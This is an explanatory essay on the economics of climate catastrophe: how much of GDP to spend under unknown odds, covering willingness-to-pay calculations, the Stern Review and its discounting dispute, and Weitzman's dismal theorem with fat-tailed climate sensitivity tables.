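# How much of GDP to spend on averting climate catastrophe when the odds are unknown

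## What the question asks and the tools for answering it

Greenhouse gases are warming the planet, and forecasts usually centre on a middling outcome. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the world is on course for 2.1 to 3.9 °C above preindustrial temperatures by 2100. Hotter outcomes and far greater damage at any given temperature are also possible, but nobody has reliable odds for either. Governments can make such outcomes less likely by cutting emissions, and economists have tried to work out how much it is reasonable to spend on this, usually as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the yearly value of what an economy produces.

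Their answers run from about one per cent to no limit. Part of the gap comes from units, since one per cent of consumption and one per cent of GDP are different sums of money. The rest comes from disagreements over how bad the worst outcomes would be, how much more a dollar matters to people who have become poor, and what rule a government should follow when the odds are unknown.

### A share of what?

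GDP is household and government consumption plus investment plus exports minus imports, as defined in *Economy, investment and finance* (2024), a statistical overview from UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body. Household consumption makes up 55.4 per cent of world GDP, government consumption 16.5 per cent and investment 26.2 per cent, according to the data aggregator MacroMicro. One per cent of world GDP, roughly a trillion dollars a year, therefore equals about 1.4 per cent of all consumption, 1.8 per cent of household consumption, 6 per cent of government consumption or almost 4 per cent of investment.

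In this literature, a share is the fraction of GDP or of consumption that a society gives up each year to reduce a risk, and the number means little unless its author says which. The source of the money also matters. People feel the loss at once if the society pays by cutting consumption, whereas diverting investment from factories and schools has little noticeable effect today but lowers later incomes.

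A policy that costs "two per cent of GDP" leaves people two per cent poorer than they would have been without it, not two per cent poorer than they are now. *Mitigation Pathways Compatible with Long-term Goals*, a chapter of the 2022 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the United Nations body that reviews climate research), defines the cost of a policy as the gap between GDP or consumption under that policy and in a baseline scenario without it. For pathways that hold warming to 1.5 °C, or return to it after an overshoot, the median cost is 0.04 percentage points of consumption growth a year. By 2100, consumption is about 3 per cent below the baseline but still well above today's level. Nearly all of these baselines are too optimistic because they omit the damage from warming, and the cost figures leave out the benefit of avoiding that damage.

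### What counts as a catastrophe

Kemp and colleagues point out that "catastrophic climate change" has no settled definition. They call warming of 3 °C or more by 2100 extreme, and they use "global catastrophic risk" for the possibility that a quarter of the world's population dies and systems such as the food supply are severely disrupted. They call the loss of a tenth of the population "decimation". They concede that these thresholds are partly arbitrary.

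Economists more often define catastrophe by lost consumption. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) describes a climate catastrophe as a rise in temperatures and sea levels so severe that it sharply reduces output and consumption, broadly understood. Most estimates of the share of GDP worth spending use a similar definition, because a percentage loss is easy to compare with a percentage cost. The definition is poorly suited to deaths, which count only if someone converts them into lost consumption. A model that tracks average consumption per head would show no loss from a disaster that killed a quarter of humanity and left the survivors as rich as before.

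### From expected value to willingness to pay

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that halves consumption for ever, and a 95 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong. These figures are close to published ones. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, put the chance of eventual warming of 6 °C or more at between 1 and 6 per cent if greenhouse gases settle at 550 parts per million, about double the preindustrial level. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, reports that Weitzman also proposed a damage function (the assumed relation between warming and economic loss) in which 6 °C of warming halves output.

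The simplest way to value removing this risk is by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A 5 per cent chance of losing 50 per cent of consumption is an expected loss of 2.5 per cent, so a society that goes by expected value would give up at most 2.5 per cent of its consumption to remove the risk.

This treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone at all times. Most economists think that a dollar matters more to someone who has few of them, and expected utility builds that in: it averages wellbeing, called utility, instead of money. The usual formula, with C for consumption, is

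U = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

η (eta) measures risk aversion, meaning how fast the value of an extra dollar rises as consumption falls. At consumption C, an extra dollar is worth C^(−η), so halving consumption makes it four times as valuable if η = 2 and sixteen times as valuable if η = 4. If η = 0, expected utility is the same as expected consumption. The utility formula would divide by zero at η = 1, so economists use the logarithm of C there. According to Martin and Pindyck, estimates of η in finance and macroeconomics range from 2 to 5. Climate economists often choose lower values, and the range from 1 to 4 covers most of the values in dispute.

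Willingness to pay (WTP) is the largest fraction of consumption, w, that society would give up "now and forever", in Martin and Pindyck's phrase, to reach some objective. Set consumption at 1 if nothing goes wrong. A society that pays w and removes the risk altogether has 1−w for certain. The most it would pay is the w that leaves it exactly as well off as keeping its money and running the risk:

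(1−w)^(1−η) = E[C^(1−η)]

E is the probability-weighted average, and the factor 1/(1−η) cancels because it appears on both sides. With η = 2 the exponent is −1, so C^(−1) is 1 in the good outcome and 2 in the bad one, where C is one half. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05, so 1−w = 1/1.05 = 0.952 and w is about 4.8 per cent. With η = 4 the exponent is −3, so C^(−3) is 8 in the bad outcome and the average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 8 = 1.35. The cube root of 1.35 is 1.105, so 1−w = 1/1.105 = 0.905 and w is about 9.5 per cent.

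The same steps give the WTP for a worse catastrophe with the same odds, one that destroys nine-tenths of consumption.

| Risk aversion | WTP to remove a 5% chance of losing half of consumption | WTP to remove a 5% chance of losing nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| None (expected value) | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| η = 1 | 3.4% | 10.9% |
| η = 2 | 4.8% | 31% |
| η = 3 | 6.7% | 59% |
| η = 4 | 9.5% | 73% |

Severity affects the WTP far more than probability does. With η = 2, doubling the chance of losing half of consumption raises the WTP from 4.8 to 9.1 per cent, whereas keeping the original chance and deepening the loss to nine-tenths raises it to 31 per cent. An analyst who knows the odds but not whether the worst case is a loss of half or of nine-tenths therefore has very little idea of the answer. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" of 2009 is the limiting case, in which the distribution of losses has a fat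 tail (extreme outcomes become unlikely only slowly) and the WTP has no upper limit.

The example leaves out time. Consumption is either 1 or one half from the start, so the result doesn't depend on time preference (δ), the yearly rate at which society discounts wellbeing merely because it lies in the future. Real climate losses lie decades or centuries ahead, and much of the dispute over the Stern Review stems from δ.

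### When nobody knows the odds

All of this took the 5 per cent as given. Cai reserves the word "risk" for cases like this, where random events have a known probability distribution. The opposite case is deep uncertainty, which the IPCC defines as a situation where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), by researchers at RAND and six other institutions, discusses this definition. The IPCC also no longer treats risk simply as probability multiplied by consequence, because in many climate problems neither number is firm.

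Climate catastrophe lies somewhere between the two. Scientists offer probabilities for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C, and Kemp and colleagues report an 18 per cent chance that it exceeds 4.5 °C. The IPCC's likely range was 2 to 4.5 °C in 2007, widened to 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 2013 after six more years of research, as Cai notes, and then narrowed to 2.5 to 4 °C. There is much less evidence on what such temperatures would do to societies, and Kemp and colleagues describe climate damages as a case of deep uncertainty.

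Suppose experts put the chance of losing half of consumption anywhere between 1 and 9 per cent. With η = 2, the WTP runs from 1.0 to 8.3 per cent of consumption. Someone who maximises expected utility and trusts all the experts equally will average their odds to 5 per cent and pay 4.8 per cent, exactly as if the 5 per cent were a known fact. Critics think this ignores something important, that nobody knows the odds. The usual defence is that a government has to choose something, and any choice implies some odds, so it may as well state them. Cai lists two alternative rules for cases without any distribution of beliefs: maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and minimax regret, which picks the option whose greatest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest.

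Precautionary reasoning starts from the same gap in knowledge but also considers timing. Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, define precaution as prudent and temporary activity when the risk is imperfectly known, and they link it to the arrival of information over time. If society will know more in thirty years, it can act now to keep its options open and revise the policy later. Waiting is low-risk only where mistakes can be reversed, and high concentrations of carbon dioxide last for centuries. Weitzman cites calculations by the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon and colleagues in which the concentration peaks at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stop. It is still about 650 after a century and about 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialization. This is a reason to act before the odds are known, but it doesn't determine how much to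 spend. The precautionary principles in treaties and regulations also differ over how serious the harm must be and how much evidence is needed.

### What the money buys

WTP measures the benefit of removing a risk. The cost of removing it depends on engineering and energy prices. Martin and Pindyck express this cost as a permanent tax on consumption, τ (tau), that raises just enough to avert the catastrophe. If only one catastrophe is in view, society should avert it when w is greater than τ. In the example with η = 2, w is 4.8 per cent, so averting the catastrophe would be worthwhile if it took a tax of 3 per cent, but not if it took 7 per cent.

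Most climate policies only reduce a risk, so we need a third figure for how much a given effort reduces it. Weitzman calculated the chance of eventual warming of 6 °C or more at different stable concentrations of greenhouse gases, under three assumptions about the upper tail of climate sensitivity. All three assumptions agree on the middle of the distribution.

| Greenhouse gases (parts per million, CO2 equivalent) | Fat tail | Intermediate tail | Thin tail |
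|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 550 | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 700 | 15% | 14% | 14% |

Holding concentrations to 500 ppm instead of 700 reduces the chance of warming by 6 °C or more by 11 percentage points if the tail is fat and by almost 14 if it is thin. If 6 °C halves consumption and η is 2, the WTP for the lower target is 9.6 per cent of consumption with the fat tail and 12.1 per cent with the thin one. The thin tail justifies the larger sum because the policy then removes nearly all the danger, whereas a good deal remains with a fat tail. The comparison also makes the fat-tailed case look less dangerous than it is, since it counts 12 °C as no worse than 6 °C, and Weitzman's fat-tailed curve still gives 12 °C a chance of about one in 200 at the lower target.

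None of these figures measures what the lower target would cost. An author who reports that society should spend some percentage on climate may mean the benefit, the cost, or a budget with an unstated effect on the risk. These can differ severalfold.

Weitzman calls such targets insurance, but concedes in a footnote that the word does not quite fit. Fire insurance compensates the owner after a fire without changing the chance of one, whereas prevention lowers that chance but provides no compensation if the house burns down anyway. McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser write that the essence of prevention is to "pay a sum to change the probabilities for the better". Economists call this self-protection, and Courbage and colleagues distinguish it from self-insurance, which makes the loss smaller, as a sea wall does.

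Insurance at a fair price would cost 2.5 per cent in the example and leave society with 97.5 per cent of its consumption whatever happened. A policy that costs 2 per cent and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 2 per cent would leave society with 49 per cent of its consumption if the catastrophe still happened, slightly less than if it had done nothing. More risk aversion therefore does not always justify more prevention. The WTP for this partial cut rises from 2.9 per cent at η = 2 to 5.5 per cent at η = 4, peaks just short of 10 per cent near η = 8, and falls to 4.7 per cent at η = 20. It falls because a very risk-averse society cares about almost nothing except the worst case, and paying for the policy makes that case worse. Such values of η lie far outside the usual range. Ordinary insurance is hardly available for a loss that strikes the whole world at once, since nobody outside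 the disaster would be left to pay the claim.

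## The Stern Review: one per cent of GDP against losses of 5 to 20 per cent

In October 2006 Nicholas Stern, a British economist and former chief economist of the World Bank, published a 700-page report on the economics of climate change. Tony Blair, then prime minister, and Gordon Brown, then chancellor, had asked him for it. The Stern Review is best known for estimating that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing at least 5 per cent of consumption, and perhaps 20 per cent, now and for ever. It put the cost of cutting emissions enough to avoid the worst of this at about 1 per cent of GDP a year.

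The Stern Review states the cost as a share of GDP and the losses as a share of consumption, but 1 per cent of GDP is about 1.4 per cent of consumption, so the gap is still wide. The losses are much harder to estimate than the cost.

### Simulating the losses

Stern's team estimated the losses with PAGE2002, a computer model by Chris Hope of Cambridge University. Integrated assessment models like this one link simple equations together. Emissions set the concentration of greenhouse gases, the concentration sets the temperature, and a damage function turns the temperature into lost output, region by region. Many quantities in these equations are uncertain, so the team ran the model a thousand times, each time drawing values for climate sensitivity, the steepness of the damage function and the other unknowns from ranges the modellers had set. This produced a thousand possible futures up to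 2200.

The team added up three layers of damage. Market impacts are losses of things that have a price, such as crops and coastal property. Non-market impacts are harm to health and the natural environment, which the modellers converted into money. The third layer is the risk of catastrophe, which Baer (2007) describes in *The worth of an ice-sheet*, a critique from the think tank EcoEquity. Once warming reaches about 5 °C, each region begins to risk losing between 5 and 20 per cent of its GDP. The chance rises by about 10 percentage points with every further degree. These numbers derive from a survey of experts that the Yale economist William Nordhaus published in 1994.

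The team also modelled two climate scenarios. In the "high climate" scenario, warming releases more greenhouse gases, such as methane from thawing permafrost. Stern's lecture *The Economics of Climate Change* (2006) reproduces most of the resulting table from chapter 6 of the Review. Each figure is a permanent percentage loss in consumption per head, starting now.

| Climate | Damage counted | Mean loss | 5th to 95th percentile |
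|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Market impacts | 2.1% | 0.3–5.9% |
| Baseline | Market impacts and catastrophe | 5.0% | 0.6–12.3% |
| Baseline | Market, catastrophe and non-market | 10.9% | 2.2–27.4% |
| High | Market impacts | 2.5% | 0.3–7.5% |
| High | Market impacts and catastrophe | 6.9% | 0.9–16.5% |
| High | Market, catastrophe and non-market | 14.4% | 2.7–32.6% |

The risk of catastrophe adds 2.9 percentage points to the losses in the baseline climate and 4.4 in the high one. The 2.9 points make up more than half of the 5 per cent that became the lower end of Stern's range. The upper end starts from the 14.4 per cent in the last row. Poor regions suffer a disproportionate share of the damage, and the Stern Review judged that giving their losses proper weight would raise the total by a quarter or more, to around 20 per cent, but it did not simulate this step.

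Baer argues that the model puts catastrophic damage far too low. In a plot of a thousand runs, this damage is practically zero up to 3 °C of warming and never exceeds about 3 per cent of output until warming is close to 4.5 °C. Yet the Review's summary chart shows irreversible melting of the Greenland ice sheet, which would eventually raise the sea by six or seven metres, starting between 1.5 and 3 °C. The model must give this event either almost no probability or almost no damage, but readers can't tell which because the calculation does not list the ice sheet separately.

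The Review's allowance for catastrophe is small at high temperatures too. At 6 °C a region has roughly a 10 per cent chance of a loss that averages 12.5 per cent of GDP, so the expected loss is little more than 1 per cent. Under Weitzman's damage function, the same warming halves output. The Review also assumes that consumption per head grows by 1.3 per cent a year in the long run. At that rate, people a century from now will consume 3.6 times as much as people today, and would still consume 2.9 times as much after losing 20 per cent. The Review's catastrophe is therefore a serious setback for people much richer than we are, and its 5 per cent figure is of little use for judging a disaster that would make our descendants poor.

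### From a path of losses to one percentage

Climate damage starts small and grows for centuries, whereas the cost of cutting emissions starts now. To compare them, Stern's team used the balanced growth equivalent, which he and James Mirrlees had introduced in 1972. They calculated expected utility over all thousand runs, then found the starting level of consumption that would yield the same utility if it grew steadily at 1.3 per cent with no risk. They did this once with climate damage and once without it. The percentage gap between the two starting levels is the loss. The *Postscript* that his team added to the Review some weeks after publication compares this loss to a yearly tax whose proceeds are wasted, and to the largest insurance premium society would pay to be rid of climate change. The loss is therefore the WTP for removing the whole problem.

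The Review sets η at 1, so utility is logarithmic and losing 10 per cent hurts a rich generation exactly as much as a poor one. This makes the conversion simple. If L is the fraction of consumption lost in year t, and B is the balanced growth equivalent, then

log(1−B) = the weighted average over all years of E[log(1−L)], where year t has the weight δe^(−δt)

The loss estimate depends heavily on how much weight each period receives. With Stern's time preference of 0.1 per cent a year, the first century receives 9.5 per cent of the weight and the years after 2200 receive 82 per cent. About 45 per cent falls after 2800. The simulation stops in 2200, so the team assumed that the percentage loss would stay at its 2200 level from then on.

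The effect is easiest to see in the scenario with the largest losses, which combines the high climate with all the layers of damage. The mean loss there is 0.4 per cent of output in 2060, 2.9 per cent in 2100 and 13.8 per cent in 2200. The balanced growth equivalent is 14.4 per cent, slightly above the highest mean loss in any year of the simulation, that of 2200, because a risk-averse society also minds the spread of possible outcomes. If we join the three mean losses with straight lines and ignore the spread, the same climate and damages give a weighted loss of 12.1 per cent at δ = 0.1 per cent, 2.3 per cent at δ = 1.5 per cent and 0.6 per cent at δ = 3 per cent.

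The climate economists Tol and Yohe (2006) accepted that a low discount rate is open to debate, but called it substandard that the loss estimate counted risk twice and held vulnerability constant for two centuries or more. The second complaint is plausible because people several times richer than we are today would presumably build better defences, though no one knows how much these would help at 7 or 8 °C.

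### The dispute over discounting

Economists usually compare sums of money at different dates by means of a discount rate, r, which works like an interest rate in reverse. For long-term questions they derive it from a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is time preference and g is the yearly growth of consumption per head. The second term reflects the fact that future people will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives Stern's rate as 1.4 per cent, much lower than the rates in earlier climate models, and quotes Nordhaus's view that the Review's results come from "an extreme assumption about discounting". Nordhaus's 2007 model used a δ of 1.5 per cent and an η of 2. Martin Weitzman of Harvard preferred 2 for each of δ, η and g. The last column shows what a loss of $1 trillion a century from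 now is worth today at each rate.

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |
| Weitzman | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $2.9 billion |

Stern's figures would justify spending up to $249 billion now to prevent the $1 trillion loss, while Weitzman's would justify barely a hundredth of that. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that the Review's call for drastic immediate action would not be justified under discounting assumptions consistent with the market. His reasoning is that the money could be invested elsewhere. If ordinary investments return 5.5 per cent a year after inflation, $4.7 billion invested now will grow to $1 trillion by the time the loss occurs, so spending fifty times as much to prevent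 the loss would leave future people poorer than they needed to be.

The public argument was mostly about δ, but δ accounts for less than half of the gap. If Stern had kept his own η and g but used Weitzman's 2 per cent for δ, his discount rate would have been 3.3 per cent and the loss would be worth $39 billion. If he had kept his own δ but used Weitzman's η and g, the rate would have been 4.1 per cent and the loss would be worth $18 billion. A person can agree with Stern that future people count equally and still reach a conclusion close to Nordhaus's, by caring more about the difference between rich and poor and expecting our descendants to be rich.

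#### A time preference made of extinction

Stern's δ of 0.1 per cent is a hazard rate, the chance per year that humanity ends from any cause. He holds that a later date of birth is no reason to count for less, so he discounts future people's welfare only for the possibility that they will never exist. A chance of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 9.5 per cent over a century, since 1 − 0.999^100 = 0.095. Stern's team had no data from which to estimate the annual rate, and almost one in ten per century is high for a figure that most discussions treated as a technicality.

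Read the same way, Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent would mean a 78 per cent chance of extinction within a century, and Weitzman's 2 per cent would mean an 87 per cent chance. But both based their figures on how people save and invest, not on the risk of extinction.

Extinction is by far the worst event in the Stern Review's calculation, but the Review assumes that emissions do not affect its probability. The risk therefore only reduces the value of acting, because it lowers the weight on people who might not be there to benefit. If warming made extinction even slightly more likely, cutting emissions would have a benefit that the estimated losses of 5 to 20 per cent do not include.

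#### What if the rate itself is uncertain?

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of the Review's formal analysis because it relied mainly on a very low discount rate. But he also argued that economists are much less sure which rate is right than they pretend, and that this uncertainty works in Stern's favour. Suppose Stern's 1.4 per cent and Weitzman's 6 per cent are equally likely to be correct. The $1 trillion loss should then be valued at the average of its values under the two rates, $249 billion and $2.9 billion, which is $126 billion. That corresponds to a single rate of about 2.1 per cent. Averaging the rates themselves would give 3.7 per cent and value the loss at only $26 billion. Over long periods the lower rate dominates because the loss is worth almost nothing at the higher one.

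Catastrophes weaken the case for a high rate in another way. The formula gives a high rate because g is positive. If consumption a century from now has fallen to half of today's level, a dollar then is worth four times as much as a dollar now at η = 2. Even after a hundred years of Weitzman's 2 per cent time preference, the loss of that future dollar counts as 55 cents today, compared with 0.3 cents if growth continues. With Stern's δ it counts as $3.62. A high η therefore lowers the value of preventing ordinary climate damage but raises the value of preventing ruin. The Review leaves out this effect almost entirely because its catastrophes never make anyone poorer than today. Weitzman's dismal theorem develops the same idea.

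### Stern's replies

The *Postscript* gave a moral reply on time preference. It compares a high δ to a grandparent who tells a grandchild that its wellbeing matters far less because it will live fifty years later, and who therefore feels free to make decisions that will harm it irreversibly. In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) find the Review's moral argument unbalanced because it ignores agent-relative ethics, a tradition going back to David Hume in which people may properly care more about those close to them than about strangers. They think most of the world's public holds this view, which would justify some discounting of distant generations. The grandparent example is a little unfortunate here, since agent-relative ethics would favour grandchildren. The implications of that ethic are quite different for people in the year 2800, who count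 for so much in the Review's sum.

In a technical annex, Stern's team also tested their assumptions by varying η, δ and the steepness of the damage function. The lower end of the range of losses fell marginally and the upper end rose. Strong action failed the cost-benefit test only when they combined high time preference with damage estimates that left out health and the environment. This is a real defence of the Review, but it also shows that the answer depends on δ for anyone who doubts the non-market figures.

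The Stern team's most important reply was that critics had focused on the wrong part of its case. *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), published in *World Economics*, says the case rested first on a detailed account of physical impacts such as water shortages, sea-level rise and extreme weather, and second on aggregate modelling over centuries, which it calls "grossly simplistic". That is probably a fair description of how Stern reached his view. But it leaves the 5 to 20 per cent estimate with less authority than most people gave it, and physical impacts, however alarming, can't be converted into a share of GDP without a model.

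The *Postscript* also compares two possible mistakes. If the science is wrong and the world spends 1 per cent of GDP on cutting emissions for a few decades, it still gains technologies that are useful for energy security and cleaner air. If the science is right and the world does not spend the money, it probably cannot undo the damage. Stern's team made the same point against Bjørn Lomborg, who wanted the money to go to projects with higher returns, arguing that the extra growth from other investments would not undo an irreversible change. The argument is persuasive about whether to act, but it does not settle how much to spend, because it would work just as well for 2 or 4 per cent of GDP.

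### What the one per cent is

The 1 per cent cost figure is the expected loss of GDP in 2050 from holding greenhouse gases to 550 parts per million. Stern's team estimated it in two ways. Adding up the extra cost of cleaner technologies gave 1 per cent, with a range from −1 to +3.5 per cent. A survey of macroeconomic model results centred on 1 per cent, plus or minus 3 percentage points. A negative cost means the policy makes the economy larger, for instance because energy savings pay for themselves. With world GDP expected to reach $100 trillion by 2050, the central figure is $1 trillion a year, and the *Postscript* likens its effect to a single 1 per cent rise in prices. Spread over more than forty years, it slows yearly growth by roughly 0.02 percentage points.

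The one per cent estimate assumes good policies and no long delay. Tol and Yohe thought it too low for other reasons. According to the abstract of their article, *A Review of the Stern Review*, the Review cuts short the period over which it counts costs, leaves out the wider effects of higher energy prices, and ignores the capital already invested in the energy sector.

In June 2008 Stern doubled his cost estimate to 2 per cent of GDP. Jowit and Wintour (2008) reported in the *Guardian* that he did so because faster climate change meant emissions had to fall more sharply. His ceiling was now about 500 parts per million. He had already said that spring that the Review underestimated the risks. *Stern Warns that Climate Change Worse Than Feared* quotes him saying that emissions were growing "much faster than we thought" and that the planet could absorb less of them. The estimate rose because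 the target was stricter and the starting point worse, while the cost of technology stayed much the same.

### Does 5 to 20 per cent justify 1 per cent?

If doing nothing would cost 10 per cent of consumption, spending 1 per cent is better, provided that it reduces the loss by more than 1 percentage point. The best amount to spend may not be 1 per cent, because it depends on how much loss each increase in spending prevents. The table gives two invented cases in which doing nothing costs 10 per cent, with all figures as percentages of consumption.

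| Spending | Case A: remaining loss | Case A: spending plus loss | Case B: remaining loss | Case B: spending plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 6.4 |

Of the amounts shown, 2 per cent is best in case A and half a per cent in case B. In both cases, one could truthfully compare a 1 per cent cost with a 10 per cent loss.

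The Review did consider extra costs and benefits when it recommended a range of 450 to 550 parts per million, and Baer reads it as concluding that anything below 450 would cost more than it was worth. He doubts that this followed from the analysis. He thinks the 1 per cent owed more to political realism, since Stern's audience would have dismissed any plan that visibly slowed growth. Baer also questions whether this kind of analysis can identify the best share of GDP to spend. Someone who thinks it worth 10 per cent of GDP to bring the risk of losing the Greenland ice sheet below 5 per cent is showing how much they value the ice sheet, and economists cannot prove that judgement wrong.

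Stern's 2008 revision allows a rough test of whether to tighten the target from 550 to 500 parts per million. If the stricter target accounts for the whole increase in cost, the step costs another 1 per cent of GDP, or about 1.4 per cent of consumption. Weitzman's figures imply that it cuts the chance of 6 °C by 2 percentage points with a fat tail and by 0.8 with a thin one. If 6 °C again halves consumption and η is 2, the WTP for the step is 1.9 per cent of consumption with the fat tail and 0.8 per cent with the thin one. This calculation understates the WTP by leaving out every benefit except a lower chance of 6 °C, and overstates it by ignoring how far in the future that warming lies. Still, the additional spending looks like a close decision, which is not apparent from comparing 1 per cent with 5 to 20.

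### Stern's view in 2026

Twenty years after the review was published, Stern wrote in the magazine *Prospect* that the science had become more worrying (*The Stern Review: 20 years on*, 30 October 2026). He now thinks warming of 2 to 2.5 °C could trigger tipping points such as the collapse of the Amazon forest and the melting of land-based ice sheets, whereas in 2006 he and his colleagues put the danger point at 3.5 or 4 °C. These changes could set each other off, displace billions of people and reverse economic growth. For events of this size, he writes, "attaching a number such as the percentage loss of GDP seems spurious".

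Stern nevertheless repeats the Review's first conclusion, that the benefits of strong and early action far outweigh the costs. The two views are compatible, because a loss too large to measure is larger than 1 per cent of GDP. But it is also larger than 2 or 5 per cent, so the conclusion still supports acting but no longer helps to decide how much the world should spend. To decide that, Stern now relies on a temperature limit of well below 2 °C and a target of net zero emissions by 2050.

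The change also affects the cost side. The Review gave even odds of passing 3 °C at 550 parts per million, the ceiling that the 1 per cent would have paid for. Baer puts the odds of passing 2 °C at about even at 450 parts per million, which Stern treated as the strictest sensible target. Both ceilings leave a large chance of reaching the temperatures at which Stern now expects the tipping points to begin, so the 1 per cent is the price of a policy that he would no longer consider safe.

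## Weitzman's dismal theorem: a willingness to pay with no upper limit

The catastrophe in the Stern Review costs a region at most a fifth of its GDP, and it strikes people who have grown much richer than we are. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, dropped both limits. He let future consumption fall arbitrarily close to zero, with deeper falls less likely, and asked what a society that maximises expected utility should pay. His answer, which he named the dismal theorem, is that the amount has no upper limit. Including ever worse outcomes in the calculation raises the justified payment until it absorbs practically all consumption. This happens because no finite amount of evidence can establish how widely the possible outcomes are spread.

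### How an unknown spread makes the tail fat

The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after all climate damage. Weitzman works with its natural logarithm, Y, so Y = 0 means the same consumption as today and Y = −2.3 means a tenth of it. An extra dollar in the future is worth C^(−η), or e^(−ηY), against 1 for a dollar today. The amount society would give up now for one more certain unit of future consumption is therefore

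E[M] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where β is the discount for time preference. Suppose that Y follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that we know its mean μ and its standard deviation s, which measures its spread. The average then works out at

E[M] = β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

This is finite for every s but rises fast. With η = 2, μ = 0 and no time preference, a guaranteed future dollar is worth $1.65 today if s = 0.5, $7.39 if s = 1 and almost $3,000 if s = 2.

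Now suppose that we don't know s. We begin with a vague belief in which the probability of a given s is proportional to s^(−k), so that large values are possible but unlikely. We then observe n values of Y. A bell curve that is twice as wide is half as high, so each observation roughly halves the odds of a very large s relative to one half its size. After n observations, the probability of a very large s is proportional to s^(−(n+k)). To find E[M] we have to average over every value s might take, and for large s the average behaves like

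∫ e^(η²s²/2) × s^(−(n+k)) ds

The exponential grows faster than any power of s can shrink, so the integral is infinite whatever the values of n and k.

Averaging bell curves of many different widths produces a Student-t distribution. Its middle looks much like a bell curve, but its tail is fat, because the probability of a very low Y shrinks only as a power of the distance from the centre. The value of a dollar rises exponentially as Y falls, so its expected value is infinite. More evidence raises n and thins the tail, but the expected value stays infinite for any finite n. Weitzman proves the same for any η above zero and any distribution whose spread we have to estimate, even one that would strictly limit losses if we knew the spread.

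Even if one more certain dollar has infinite value, the WTP to remove the risk can be limited. The WTP depends on expected utility, and it reaches 100 per cent of consumption only if η is greater than 1. With Stern's η of 1, utility equals Y, which has a finite average after a few observations, so society would pay only a limited share of its consumption.

The infinity also comes from almost total losses of consumption. Take η = 2 and n + k = 20, and let forecasts centre on today's consumption. As Y falls, probability multiplied by the value of a dollar keeps falling until Y is roughly −10, which would reduce an income of $10,000 a year to 45 cents, and then starts to climb. If n + k is 5, the climb starts near Y = −2.5, a loss of about 92 per cent. The theorem therefore has much more force where evidence is scarce, and Weitzman argues that climate is such a case. We know a lot about the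 orbits and past collisions of asteroids, but nobody has seen a planet receive this much greenhouse gas this quickly.

### The odds of extreme warming

The theorem is a statistical result, and it matters for climate policy only if ruinous warming is reasonably likely. Weitzman took his odds from the 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the IPCC cited in 2007. On average, these studies gave a 5 per cent chance of a sensitivity above 7 °C, and he put the chance of one above 10 °C at about 1 per cent. He then allowed for the carbon that warming releases from thawing permafrost and other soils. Without any feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. Feedbacks of total strength g multiply this by 1/(1−g), so a sensitivity of 7 °C corresponds to g = 0.83. Released carbon adds about 0.067 to g, which raises the warming to 11.5 °C. The same addition raises 10 °C to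 22.6 °C, because 1−g is already close to zero.

Weitzman rounded these results to a 5 per cent chance of more than 10 °C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20 °C, which he called "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) leaves out the released carbon and compares two curves for climate sensitivity that both give a 50 per cent chance of at least 3 °C and a 15 per cent chance of at least 4.5 °C. One has the fat tail of a Pareto distribution, in which probabilities fall as a power of the temperature, and the other has the thin tail of a normal distribution.

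| Climate sensitivity of at least | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 °C | 15% | 15% |
| 6 °C | 6% | 2% |
| 10 °C | 1.4% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 12 °C | 0.8% | 1 in 3 billion |

The two curves agree closely in the range that scientists can test but differ by a factor of 20,000 at 10 °C. The same disagreement appears in estimates of the chance that a given stable concentration of greenhouse gases eventually causes warming of 10 °C or more.

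| Greenhouse gases (parts per million, CO2 equivalent) | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.83% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 600 | 1.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 700 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 800 | 4.8% | 0.64% |
| 900 | 6.6% | 2.1% |

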